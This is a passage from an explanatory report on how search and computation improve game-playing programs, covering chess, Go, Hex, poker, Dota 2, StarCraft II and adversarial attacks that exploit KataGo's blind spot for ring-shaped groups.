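| 100 | 10,000 | 48% | 2,456 (2,400–2,512) | +798 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 45% | 2,925 (2,875–2,977) | +469 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 52% | 3,114 (3,065–3,163) | +189 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 53% | 3,251 (3,206–3,297) | +137 |

Search added 1,593 points without changing the network. Half of the gain came from the first 100 passes, and less than a tenth came from the last 90,000. Braun estimates that even the longest search takes less than five seconds.

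The table also shows how much search the network's knowledge replaced. With no look-ahead, the network came close to matching a Stockfish that examined 1,000 positions. At 100 passes, Stockfish needed about 100 positions to match each pass, but at 100,000 passes it needed only about two. The network's knowledge saves the most search when there is little time to search. A larger network might keep more of its advantage, as AlphaZero's did in its match with an older Stockfish.

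These are one author's results from one training run, and nobody else appears to have repeated them. The ratings also depend on an earlier calibration of Stockfish 13 at different limits, which Braun read off a published curve. His error ranges account for chance variation in 100 games but not for mistakes in that calibration. The gains also depend on the choice of opponent. With the easier of the two opponents at every search setting, the last three gains become 495, 245 and 179 points. They still shrink, but the last one is almost a third larger than in the table. The scale isn't directly linked to human ratings, so a rating of 3,251 doesn't mean the program would beat Magnus Carlsen by the margin the Elo formula gives.

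The gains may have shrunk because strong chess players often draw, even if search was still finding as many improvements. In the match behind the 3,251 rating, 56 of the 100 games were drawn, compared with 18 in the match behind the 2,456 rating. When most games are drawn, a program can find better moves and still gain few points.

The settings also differed in how many passes ran at once. Braun ran one at a time for 100 and 1,000 passes, four at a time for 10,000, and sixteen at a time for 100,000. When passes run in a batch, the program has to choose a path for each one before it has the results of the others. In a separate test at 1,000 passes, running sixteen at a time lowered playing strength by about 45 points but made the match more than ten times as fast. At 100 passes, it lowered playing strength by about 235 points. A search of 100 passes in batches of sixteen has only about six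 rounds to learn from earlier results, while one of 1,000 passes has more than sixty. The drug company with its thousand parallel trials faces the same problem. The chess result suggests that running trials in parallel does little harm when there are many rounds, but much more when there are only a few.

Braun also tried to use search more efficiently during training. A learned rule gave more passes to positions that seemed to need them and fewer to the rest, while keeping the average about the same. The resulting move probabilities came closer to those of a much deeper search, but the networks trained on them were 60 to 100 points weaker than comparable networks that had searched every position equally. Braun suggests that the network may learn little from easy positions, where a short search already agrees with a long one.

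### AlphaGo Zero with and without look-ahead

The gap was even larger in Go. Silver and colleagues found that five seconds of search per move raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 points, from 3,055 to 5,185. Taken literally, the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program. Nobody could measure such a ratio directly. The ratings come from a tournament that included programs of intermediate strength, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is large enough to leave no doubt that search mattered.

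Training had made AlphaGo Zero's network a strong player even without search. It was rated only 89 points below the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion, and that version searched on 176 graphics chips. By the Elo formula, the network would take more than a third of the points against that version.

The network had learned from 29 million self-play games in which the program searched before every move, so removing look-ahead from the finished program doesn't remove the effect of search on its training. The 2,130 points therefore measure only what search adds during play. Measuring search's full contribution would require training a second network for the same time without search.

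Silver and colleagues compared the self-taught program with one that had the same network design and search but was trained on games between people. The human-trained program was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Learning from games played with search produced the stronger player, though the self-taught program also had the advantage of generating as many new games as it needed.

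### Trading training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training can replace search during play. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite sides. The board is easy to enlarge, and an existing program plays perfectly on sizes up to 9 × 9, so Jones could measure how far his programs fell short of perfect play. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved copies during training, and played the copies against one another.

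Once a network played better than random, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points until its play was nearly perfect. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. On the 9 × 9 board, the best network reached nearly perfect play in just under three hours on a single graphics card.

Jones noticed that a program with twice its opponent's training computation won about two-thirds of its games, just as in a simple contest between random guessers. Suppose one player draws $m$ random numbers, the other draws $n$ from the same range, and the highest number wins. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability $m/(m+n)$. With twice as many draws, that is 2/3. In general, the odds equal the ratio of the draws, and putting those odds into the Elo formula gives a rating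 lead of

$$d = 400\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{m}{n}\right).$$

Ten times as many draws therefore add 400 points to a player's rating, whatever the rating was before. Jones's figure of 500 points is slightly higher. He thinks the similarity may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows that even the crudest kind of search can raise a rating steadily.

An Elo rating reflects how often a player wins, not how much better it plays. In the earlier example of random designs with bell-curve quality, the best of 1,000 was only 0.73 standard deviations better than the best of 100, and further tenfold increases brought still smaller improvements. Yet the best of 1,000 beats the best of 100 in ten contests out of eleven, and the best of a million beats the best of 100,000 just as often. Any advantage that wins is enough in a game, but a patient gains little from a drug that is reliably better than another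 by a tiny margin. So steady Elo gains in games don't imply steady gains in fields where the size of the improvement matters.

Jones then varied the search his trained Hex programs could do during play, from 1 to 512 positions in the tree. More search improved play slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the program neared its limit. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training let a program reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. A program that needed a tree of 450 positions would need about 30 after ten times as much training, and about 2 after a hundred times as much. Jones had expected improving play through search to take much less compute than improving it through training, because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

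Jones's programs searched a tree of 64 positions before every move of their training games, so much of the training computation was itself search.

The exchange rate may not hold for other games. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) kept search at 300 passes per move and made the networks larger. In Connect Four and Pentago, larger networks played better. In checkers and Oware, an African board game, strength rose with size at first, but the largest networks were weaker than the medium-sized ones. Games of checkers and Oware can unfold in many ways but end in a fairly small set of positions, so these positions appear very often in the training data. Neumann and Gros found that the largest networks became better at judging them and worse at judging early positions, which matter more for the result.

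### Comparing different programs over the decades

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared many different programs instead of varying one. (Neil Thompson is an MIT researcher, not the Ken Thompson of Belle.) From 31 chess programs built between 1957 and 2019, they calculated that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points. For Go, the figure was 246 points, based on 104 observations. The chess result is close to the Deep Blue team's planning estimate of about 200 points from a machine ten times as fast.

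Such figures are weaker evidence than Belle's matches or Braun's, because programs with more computing power were usually newer and so also had better pruning methods and value estimates. The study found that chess programs improved by 37.6 points a year on average, while their computing power grew by 38% a year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Dividing 37.6 by 0.14 gives about 270 points per tenfold increase, close to the study's 242. We would get almost the same number even if half the improvement had come from better programming, as long as programming had improved steadily over the same years.

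Thompson and colleagues report that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings, and they attribute the other 12% to algorithms and everything else. This overstates the contribution of computing power, because the 88% measures how closely the programs follow a straight line and so includes any advance that coincided with faster machines. The study cites an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him on a machine with far more computing power. In Go, computing power explains only 49% of the variation.

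They defend their causal language on the grounds that engineers in these fields have run their own experiments, in which more computation improved results. For chess that is true, and Ken Thompson's matches are an example. But those experiments show that computing power helps. They don't show that 242 is the right number for any particular program, and the measurements on single programs vary widely:

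| Program or sample | What increased tenfold | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Belle, chess (the rule of thumb) | Speed | about 330 |
| Houdini 3, chess | Positions per move, from 2,000 | about 890 |
| Houdini 3, chess | Positions per move, up to 4 million | about 330 |
| Braun, chess | Passes, 100 to 1,000 | 469 |
| Braun, chess | Passes, 10,000 to 100,000 | 137 |
| Jones, Hex | Training computation | about 500 |
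| Thompson and colleagues, 31 chess programs | Computing power | 242 |
| Thompson and colleagues, Go programs | Computing power | 246 |

Ratings across the history of chess programs can follow a straight line even though each program gains less and less from extra search, because later programs have better value estimates and start from a higher rating. If this explains the straight line, faster machines alone would not have kept ratings rising at the same rate.

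### Strong chess without search during play

The best counterexample to the importance of search is a chess program that judges moves from the current position, without playing out what follows while it plays. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on 10 million chess games. The largest version, with 270 million adjustable numbers, reached a grandmaster-strength rating of 2895 against human players in blitz, or fast chess, on the website Lichess. Larger versions were consistently stronger than smaller ones.

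The transformer's Lichess rating of 2895 isn't comparable with Carlsen's record of 2882 in official tournaments, because Lichess has its own scale. Blitz also leaves people little time to calculate, which favours a program that answers at once. The transformer's rating was lower against other programs on the site. Possible reasons given in the paper include a different pool of players, small technical problems, and programs being better than people at exploiting its weaknesses. The last reason matters most here because an opponent that searches can find tactical mistakes that a person would miss in a fast game.

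More importantly, the transformer's knowledge came from search. It learned from positions that Stockfish had evaluated, as *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) explains, and Stockfish evaluates positions by searching. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network, which can then play without searching. "Amortized" in the paper's title has much the same meaning, since a large amount of computation is done once and spread over every later use.

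The chess network BT4, part of the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, has a similar history. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that it plays at grandmaster level using only its policy. In a small test, it won all five games against a person rated above 2100. But BT4 learned from self-play with tree search, following AlphaZero's method.

So these programs show that strong chess doesn't require search during play. They don't show that a program can reach this level without any search, because in both cases another process had already done an enormous amount of it. Jones's exchange rate between training and search implies the same for Hex, where enough training could let his programs reduce their search to a single position.

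A fairer test would train a network of the same size only on human games, without engine evaluations, and let it play without look-ahead. None of these experiments did quite that. Silver and colleagues came closest with a Go network trained on human games, but it used search when it played. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) offers another partial comparison, giving GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI language model, an estimated rating of 1700. That is far below the transformer's rating, but OpenAI didn't build the model for chess, so the difference doesn't show how much Stockfish's evaluations contributed. Even human games reflect some search, since the players calculated before they moved.

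Search in training is not enough either if the network is too small to retain the results. Braun's program searched throughout its training, but its network reached a rating of only 1,658 without look-ahead. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer is more than 40 times as large. The two networks' ratings are on different scales, but Ruoss and colleagues also found that size mattered when they varied it in their own experiment.

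Whether the search happens before or during the game makes little difference to the wider claim that AI search progresses more slowly where trials take more time or money, because someone has to run the trials either way. A robot might one day choose a good grasp without trying alternatives, but only if its training included enough grasps that had succeeded or failed.

### How the value estimate limits search

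The same amount of search can strengthen one program much more than another. Hans Berliner, who developed the chess machine HiTech, removed most of its chess knowledge to make a second version, LoTech. When he varied the two programs' speed, their ratings followed very different curves.

Braun trained a second network, with 13.4 times fewer parameters, to imitate the original. Against the same Stockfish opponent, the small network earned a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 passes per move, and the original earned 2,823 with 1,000. These ratings are about equal given the error ranges, so the small network needed roughly 100 times as many passes to match the original. The difference in time was less than a hundredfold because the small network runs faster. When both used 100,000 passes per move, the original was 378 points ahead.

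Silver and colleagues kept AlphaGo's thinking time at five seconds and varied the network, training four designs on the same collection of self-play games. A more modern design added over 600 points, and combining the policy and value estimates in one network added about 600 more. Part of the second gain came from efficiency, because a program that runs one network instead of two can make more passes in five seconds. Still, better networks added more than a thousand points in total at a fixed thinking time, compared with 2,130 from look-ahead on the same scale.

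*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* tests the point across many games. The researchers used a language model to write and repeatedly improve two kinds of program: search procedures that would work for any game, and evaluators, which are rules for judging positions in a particular game. Because the two were separate, the researchers could combine any search procedure with any evaluator.

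A better procedure could greatly reduce the amount of search needed. In Leduc poker, a tiny poker game used for testing, one of the new procedures with 100 simulations was harder to exploit than the standard method with 1,000. Across the 50 games used in development, the new procedures ranked above the standard one in about 65%. But when both used neural networks that were already trained and held fixed, that figure fell to 53%, and the margin of error was large enough that the two may have been equally good.

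Dedicated engines still won nearly every game at their middle and top settings. Even against the engines' easiest settings, the new programs scored at most 7% in chess and 10% in 9 × 9 Go, though they scored 32% to 41% in Othello. The paper concludes that the evaluator limits what search can achieve. The losses alone don't prove this, because the engines may also have had better search. A comparison of evaluators gives stronger evidence. When programs used the same search procedures with either written rules or small neural networks, those with written rules won almost every match, and only they scored any points against the engines.

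The card game Hearts was an even clearer case, because extra search brought no consistent benefit. The program did about as well when it just followed its written rules for choosing a card. Hearts has exact rules and an undisputed score, and a computer can play out a hand almost instantly, but a player cannot see the other players' cards. Every simulation must start from a guess about who holds which cards, and running more simulations doesn't correct a bad way of guessing.

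## The record of matches against human champions

Matches between programs show how much search adds, but their ratings have no fixed link to human ones. To find out whether a program is better than the best people, somebody has to arrange games between them. These are the best-known results:

| Program and game | Human side | Result for the program | Conditions | Search or practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
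| Chinook, checkers | Marion Tinsley, 1992 | Lost 2–4, with 33 draws | Standard rules | Alpha-beta search and an endgame database |
| Chinook, checkers | Tinsley, 1994 | Six draws, then Tinsley withdrew | Standard rules | About 19 half-moves ahead, with a larger database |
| Deep Blue, chess | Garry Kasparov, 1996 | Lost 2–4 | Six games at tournament speed | About 100 million positions a second |
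| Deep Blue, chess | Kasparov, 1997 | Won 3½–2½ | Six games at tournament speed | About 200 million positions a second |
| AlphaGo, Go | Lee Sedol, 2016 | Won 4–1 | Two hours each, then a minute a move | Tree search on 48 specialised chips, after training on human games and self-play |
| Libratus, poker | Four professionals, 2017 | Won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands | 120,000 two-player hands | Millions of processor hours beforehand, then search during play |
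| Pluribus, poker | 13 professionals, five at a time, 2019 | Won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands | 10,000 six-player hands | Eight days of self-play on one server, then search during play |
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II | Two professionals, 2018–19 | Won 10–0 in private, lost 0–1 live | One map, one of three races | Up to 200 simulated years per network, no look-ahead |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | The team OG, 2019 | Won 2–0 | 17 of 117 characters | About 45,000 simulated years, no look-ahead |

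In poker, the big blind is a compulsory bet that players also use as a unit for winnings. Some of these results rest on very few games, and in others the organisers had simplified the game.

### Checkers, chess and Go

Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta built the checkers program Chinook, which combined alpha-beta search with a database of perfect play for positions with few pieces left. Tinsley had lost only a handful of games in four decades when he beat it in 1992. In the rematch, they drew six games before he fell ill and gave up his title. Chinook became champion, but the match didn't show which of them was better. In 2007 Schaeffer's group proved by computer that neither side can force a win at checkers, and the proof gave Chinook a way of playing that never loses. Chess and Go have far too many positions to be solved this way.

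Deep Blue's victory in 1997 was also narrow. Over its two matches with Kasparov, he scored 6½ points out of 12, although IBM had improved the machine in between. Suppose the two sides in the second match had been exactly equal, with half of all games drawn, as half of these were. The points from one game then have the same distribution as two coin flips with half a point for each head. A six-game match amounts to twelve flips, and a player needs at least seven heads to win it:

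$$P(\text{win the match})=\frac12\left(1-\frac{\binom{12}{6}}{2^{12}}\right)\approx 0.39.$$

So an opponent no better than Kasparov would have beaten him 39% of the time. In the second game he resigned a position that, according to later analysis, he could have drawn. If he had drawn it and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. He was also shaken when Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns in that game and quietly improved its position instead. He suspected that a grandmaster had helped it.

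Longer series of games measure relative strength better. Grandmasters played leading programs in six Harvard Cup events between 1989 and 1995, and the humans scored more points every time, though the programs' share rose from 16% in the first event to 35% in the last. Even after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, three matches in 2002 and 2003 between top players and programs on ordinary computers were drawn. Programs did not win decisively until 2005 and 2006, when the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost the last major match of this kind. Chess programs therefore took about a decade to go from challenging the best humans to clearly surpassing them, and Deep Blue's victory came partway through that period.

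AlphaGo's 4–1 score against Lee Sedol was more convincing, but a player facing an equal opponent would still do at least that well in 19% of five-game matches. Later results settled the question. A stronger version won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, which makes a true win rate below 95% unlikely, though those games were fast and fast games favour a computer. Another version beat Ke Jie, the highest-ranked player, 3–0 in 2017.

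In the game AlphaGo lost to Lee, he found a move that its network had given a probability of about one in 10,000, and AlphaGo's play then deteriorated. Lee nevertheless came to think of such programs as an "entity that cannot be defeated", a remark quoted in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023).

### Search when the cards are hidden

Poker has exact rules and a clear result, but players cannot see each other's cards. A program could guess the hidden cards and search as if the guess were right, but the experiments with Hearts showed that extra search helps little in that case. In poker, the guess also has to account for bluffing. To infer a player's hand from a bet, the program has to consider how that player would have bet with other hands.

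Suppose there is $100 in the pot. Ann holds either a winning hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and Ben can't tell which. She may bet another $100, and he must then match it or fold. If she bets only with winning hands, Ben can safely fold every time. If she also bets with every worthless hand, he should always call. Let $b$ be the share of her bets that are bluffs. A call wins $200 against a bluff and loses $100 otherwise, so on average Ben gains

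$$200b-100(1-b)=300b-100,$$

which is zero when $b=1/3$. Ann achieves this by betting with all her winning hands and half of her worthless ones. Her bluff wins $100 when Ben folds and loses $100 when he calls, so it breaks even if he calls half the time.

With these strategies, neither player can do better by changing only their own play. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Ann earns an average of $75 per deal, compared with $50 if she never bluffed and Ben folded to every bet.

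A chess program can evaluate a position from the board alone, but a poker program can't evaluate a hand from the visible cards and bets alone, because the meaning of a bet depends on how often the player bluffs. Suppose Ann has a 50% chance of holding the winning hand and always bets when she does. If she also bets with half her losing hands, the chance that she has the winning hand rises to 67% after she bets. If she bets with all of them, it stays at 50%. A poker program therefore has to keep a probability for every hand each player might hold and work out a strategy for all those hands together. In Texas hold'em, the game that Libratus and Pluribus played, each player has two private cards, which makes 1,326 possible hands.

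The standard way to find such a strategy is counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play. After each round, the program works out how much better each action would have done than the strategy it used, and adds up these differences, called regrets. In the simplest version, the regret for action $a$ after $T$ rounds and the probability of playing it next are

$$R_T(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(a)-u_t(\sigma_t)\big],\qquad
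\sigma_{T+1}(a)=\frac{\max(R_T(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R_T(b),0)},$$

where $u_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$ and $u_t(\sigma_t)$ is what the strategy earned on average. If no action has a positive regret, the program gives them all the same probability.

Suppose Ann starts by bluffing with half of her worthless hands, and Ben starts by calling only 20% of the time. A bluff then earns $60 on average and giving up earns nothing, so her mixture earns $30. Her regret is +30 for bluffing and −30 for giving up, so in the next round she always bluffs. Ben now gains by calling, so his regret for calling grows and he calls more often, until bluffing becomes a mistake. The strategies keep swinging, but their averages over many rounds approach the equilibrium. In a full game, the program weights the regrets at each decision by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices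 lead there, which is why they are called "counterfactual" regrets.

Two-player no-limit hold'em, in which players may bet any amount they have, is far too large to solve this way directly. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to first compute a rough strategy for a simplified game that grouped similar hands and allowed only certain bets. During play, it searched the rest of the hand in more detail. Unlike in chess, a new strategy could seem better against the hands the opponent was likely to hold but give the opponent a reason to reach that point with different ones. Libratus therefore searched for strategies that gave none of the opponent's possible hands a better result than the rough strategy did.

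The match lasted 20 days. To reduce the role of luck, the organisers dealt each hand twice with the sides reversed, so that a professional in another room held the cards Libratus had. The professionals compared notes in the evenings and looked for weaknesses in Libratus's play, while Libratus computed better responses overnight to the bet sizes they had used most. Its lead was far too large to be luck. Four people are a small sample of the world's best players, but the result is much stronger evidence than six games of chess.

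Pluribus, by Brown and Sandholm, extended the approach to six players. It searched only a limited distance ahead and assumed that each player could continue from there in any of four ways: following the original plan, or leaning towards folding, calling or raising. In a two-player game, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if the players take turns in each seat, but this guarantee does not hold with more players.

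The evidence for Pluribus is also weaker. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, but the standard error was 2.5 even after a statistical correction for luck, so the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 10. In a separate experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and the copies beat them by 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. Together, these results make it likely that Pluribus was better than the professionals it faced.

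### Video games without look-ahead

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI Five chose an action about 7.5 times a second, or roughly 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. At each step it had between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions, and much of the map was hidden. Even with 8,000 actions, looking two steps ahead for a single hero, about a quarter of a second of play, would mean considering 64 million sequences.

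OpenAI Five did not look ahead during play and took each action directly from its policy. Its search took place in training, where it played four-fifths of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. OpenAI (2019) puts the total at about 45,000 years of play over ten months. A professional who plays eight hours a day for ten years accumulates about 3.3 years of play, so the training equals about 13,500 such careers.

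Loop time was a problem even here. A training game could take two hours, and by the time it finished, the network had changed so much that the data were often useless or harmful. The researchers therefore had the machines send in data roughly every minute during the game. In experiments on early training, a delay of a few minutes slowed learning significantly. Using more machines to collect eight times as much data for each update reached a given skill level only about 2.5 times sooner, though Berner and colleagues think the benefit may be greater later in training.

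In 2018 OpenAI Five lost on stage to two professional teams, which Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* identifies as paiN Gaming and the Chinese all-star team Big God. OpenAI attributes the later improvement to eight times as much training computation. In April 2019 the new version beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games. The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019) describes the win as comfortable. But a team only as strong as OG would win both games a quarter of the time.

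OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, but without them it still won 99.0%. The results show that few ordinary players could beat it, but they are weaker evidence of how it would do against professionals.

Berner and colleagues call the program superhuman. The main objection is that it played a reduced version of Dota. It could handle only 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed items that let a player control several units at once. Two teams can be filled in about 4.9 million ways with 17 heroes, compared with about 22 quadrillion with 117. Many of those line-ups are probably much alike, but the size of the pool still mattered. When OpenAI trained the program with up to 25 heroes, it reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new ones and was improving too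 slowly to reach professional level before the match.

Hand-written rules also decided which items OpenAI Five's heroes bought. The program received all the information it was allowed to have at once, as numbers, whereas people have to click around the map. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a typical person responding to something they see. Berner and colleagues don't think the difference in information mattered much, but no match tested that. OpenAI Five was probably better than the best teams at the reduced game, but OpenAI retired it from competition, so we don't know whether it could have beaten them at full Dota.

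AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, had a more impressive score, but its wins were weaker evidence that it had surpassed human experts. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to none each. Equal opponents would almost never lose ten games in a row, but all ten were played on one map with one of the game's three races, which wasn't TLO's usual race. AlphaStar could also see everything visible on the map without moving a camera, and in some battles it issued precise commands far faster than a person can. DeepMind argued that AlphaStar's decisions had won the games, while critics pointed to its bursts of speed. A version that had to move a camera lost to MaNa in a live game in January 2019.

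DeepMind then limited AlphaStar's speed, made it view the map through the game's camera and trained it to play all three races. The new version played anonymously online and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players in Europe, which DeepMind called grandmaster level. The online matches were a fairer test than the private ones, but the very best players may still have been better than AlphaStar, so it doesn't meet this report's definition of superhuman.

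### What Sutton concluded

Sutton (2019) draws on victories like these in *The Bitter Lesson* to argue that AI researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their programs. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off, and a method that uses more computation eventually overtakes it. He recalls that many chess researchers were dismayed when Deep Blue's massive search succeeded where their attempts to imitate human understanding had not. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In Sutton's view, search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as computation grows, and computation will keep growing because its price is falling.

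In most of the famous matches, the programs combined search with human knowledge, so the record supports Sutton's claim about computation better than his claim about knowledge. Deep Blue used a handmade value estimate and data from 700,000 grandmaster games. AlphaGo and AlphaStar both learned from human games before they improved through self-play. Researchers used their familiarity with Dota to choose rewards for OpenAI Five, such as rewards for collecting resources, and these were important for successful training. AlphaZero is a better example for Sutton, because it surpassed earlier programs without using human games.

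A more serious objection is that all these games came with a perfect simulator. Cheaper computation lowers the cost of simulating a game, but a robot arm still needs a minute for each grasp. When OpenAI announced the victory over OG, it acknowledged that its methods need amounts of experience that can be impractical outside a game or simulation. Berner and colleagues likewise expect their methods to work for any two-sided contest that can be simulated hundreds of thousands of times in parallel.

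Sutton's other examples partly answer this objection. Speech recognition and computer vision had no simulator, yet statistical methods with more data and computation beat systems built on expert knowledge of sounds and shapes. But those methods learned from existing recordings and pictures, and didn't have to try out actions. They support his claim about learning, but for search he relies on chess and Go, where trials were already quick and exact.

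Matches also can't show how search performs without trials that are easy to repeat and a clear way to judge the results, because hardly anyone would stage a match without these conditions. A public contest needs clear rules, a result both sides accept and an end within a few hours or days, so there are no championship matches in work such as running a hospital. The victories therefore fit the claim that search needs these conditions, but almost none of them could have contradicted it. They do rule out some other explanations. Poker and Dota show that search doesn't require complete information, and OpenAI Five shows that it can help even when there is no time to look ahead during play.

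### A superhuman Go program that amateurs can beat

By 2022 the strongest publicly available Go program was KataGo, which learns by AlphaZero's method and plays far better than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it learned to beat them. It learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

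A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker exploited a technicality by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. Some Go players objected that KataGo would have won under human rules. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing too early and trained a second attacker.

The second attacker found a real weakness. In Go, connected stones form a group, and a group comes off the board when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo typically put its own chances above 99% until shortly before it lost the whole group, often until the move before. The attacker made 600 passes of search per move and won most games even when KataGo searched vastly more:

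| KataGo's passes per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 search passes per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million passes take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search helped KataGo but couldn't make up for a value estimate that was badly wrong about rings.

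The attacker wasn't good at Go in general, and even human amateurs could beat it. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. In effect, Wang and colleagues used search to find a flaw that self-play had missed. They could do so because they had an exact copy of their opponent to practise against, which Kasparov and Lee never had.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 search passes per move. Other people have since used the same approach against several top programs.

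KataGo is superhuman in ordinary games, in the sense that it would beat any professional who played normally and didn't know about the weakness. It is not reliably better than opponents who have studied it, since an informed amateur beats it most of the time. Other programs with good records may also have weaknesses that no one has found. KataGo had been available for about three years, and professionals had used it to study their own games, before anyone is known to have exploited its flaw, while the public had four days to look for one in OpenAI Five.

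KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, with no victories in 50 games against one later version that used only 32 passes per move. But after more training, the attacker could beat the new versions too. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two of their own. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was the cause. Each defence still lost many games to a newly trained attacker:

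| Defence | KataGo's passes per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. *Beyond the Board*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 passes. After the nine rounds, an attacker that had not seen any of the earlier versions won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 passes, but only 4% when it used 4,096. But KataGo kept learning to resist particular attacks without learning the general idea, which Tseng and colleagues say is easy to explain to a human beginner. They also found another weakness, in which KataGo gave away two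 stones for no reason. A rule against repeating earlier positions then kept it from recapturing, which let the attacker revive a dead group. That attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 passes.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes the two designs. On 24 games from the original attack, it reduced the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. This suggests that a network's design can help it recognise rings. But these attacks were made against KataGo before the new network existed, and KataGo had also learned to resist old attacks, only to be beaten by new ones.

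Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become secure if it trained against enough different attacks, but finding them takes a lot of computation. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. They also suggest methods closer to those used in poker, which aim for a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Libratus withstood 20 days of professionals looking for its weaknesses, although they had no copy of it to practise against.

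## Experiments with an imperfect simulator or an imperfect checker

KataGo had exact rules and scoring, but its value estimate was flawed. Outside board games, the simulator and the checker can also be wrong. Researchers have studied these two faults separately, by making a program learn its own simulator or by letting it search against a checker they knew was flawed.

### How errors in a simulator add up

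Suppose a simulator predicts each step correctly with probability $p$, and one wrong step spoils everything after it. If the errors are independent, the chance that it is right throughout $n$ steps is $p^n$:

| Right per step | Right for 10 steps | Right for 100 steps | Right for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

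To plan ten times as far ahead with the same reliability, a program needs a simulator with about a tenth of the errors.

The formula overstates the harm from simulator mistakes that don't affect the outcome, as when a simulated robot arm moves slightly too fast but still reaches the cup. It understates the harm when the first mistake leads to a situation the simulator was never trained on, because the next prediction is then more likely to be wrong too.

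Comparing more plans also raises the chance that a simulator error affects the choice. If a program compares 35 plans of ten steps each, using the simulator that is right 99% of the time, each plan's forecast has a 90% chance of being correct, but the chance that all 35 are correct is only 3%. If one of the wrong forecasts is too favourable, the program will tend to choose that plan. Minimax favours overrated moves for the same reason.

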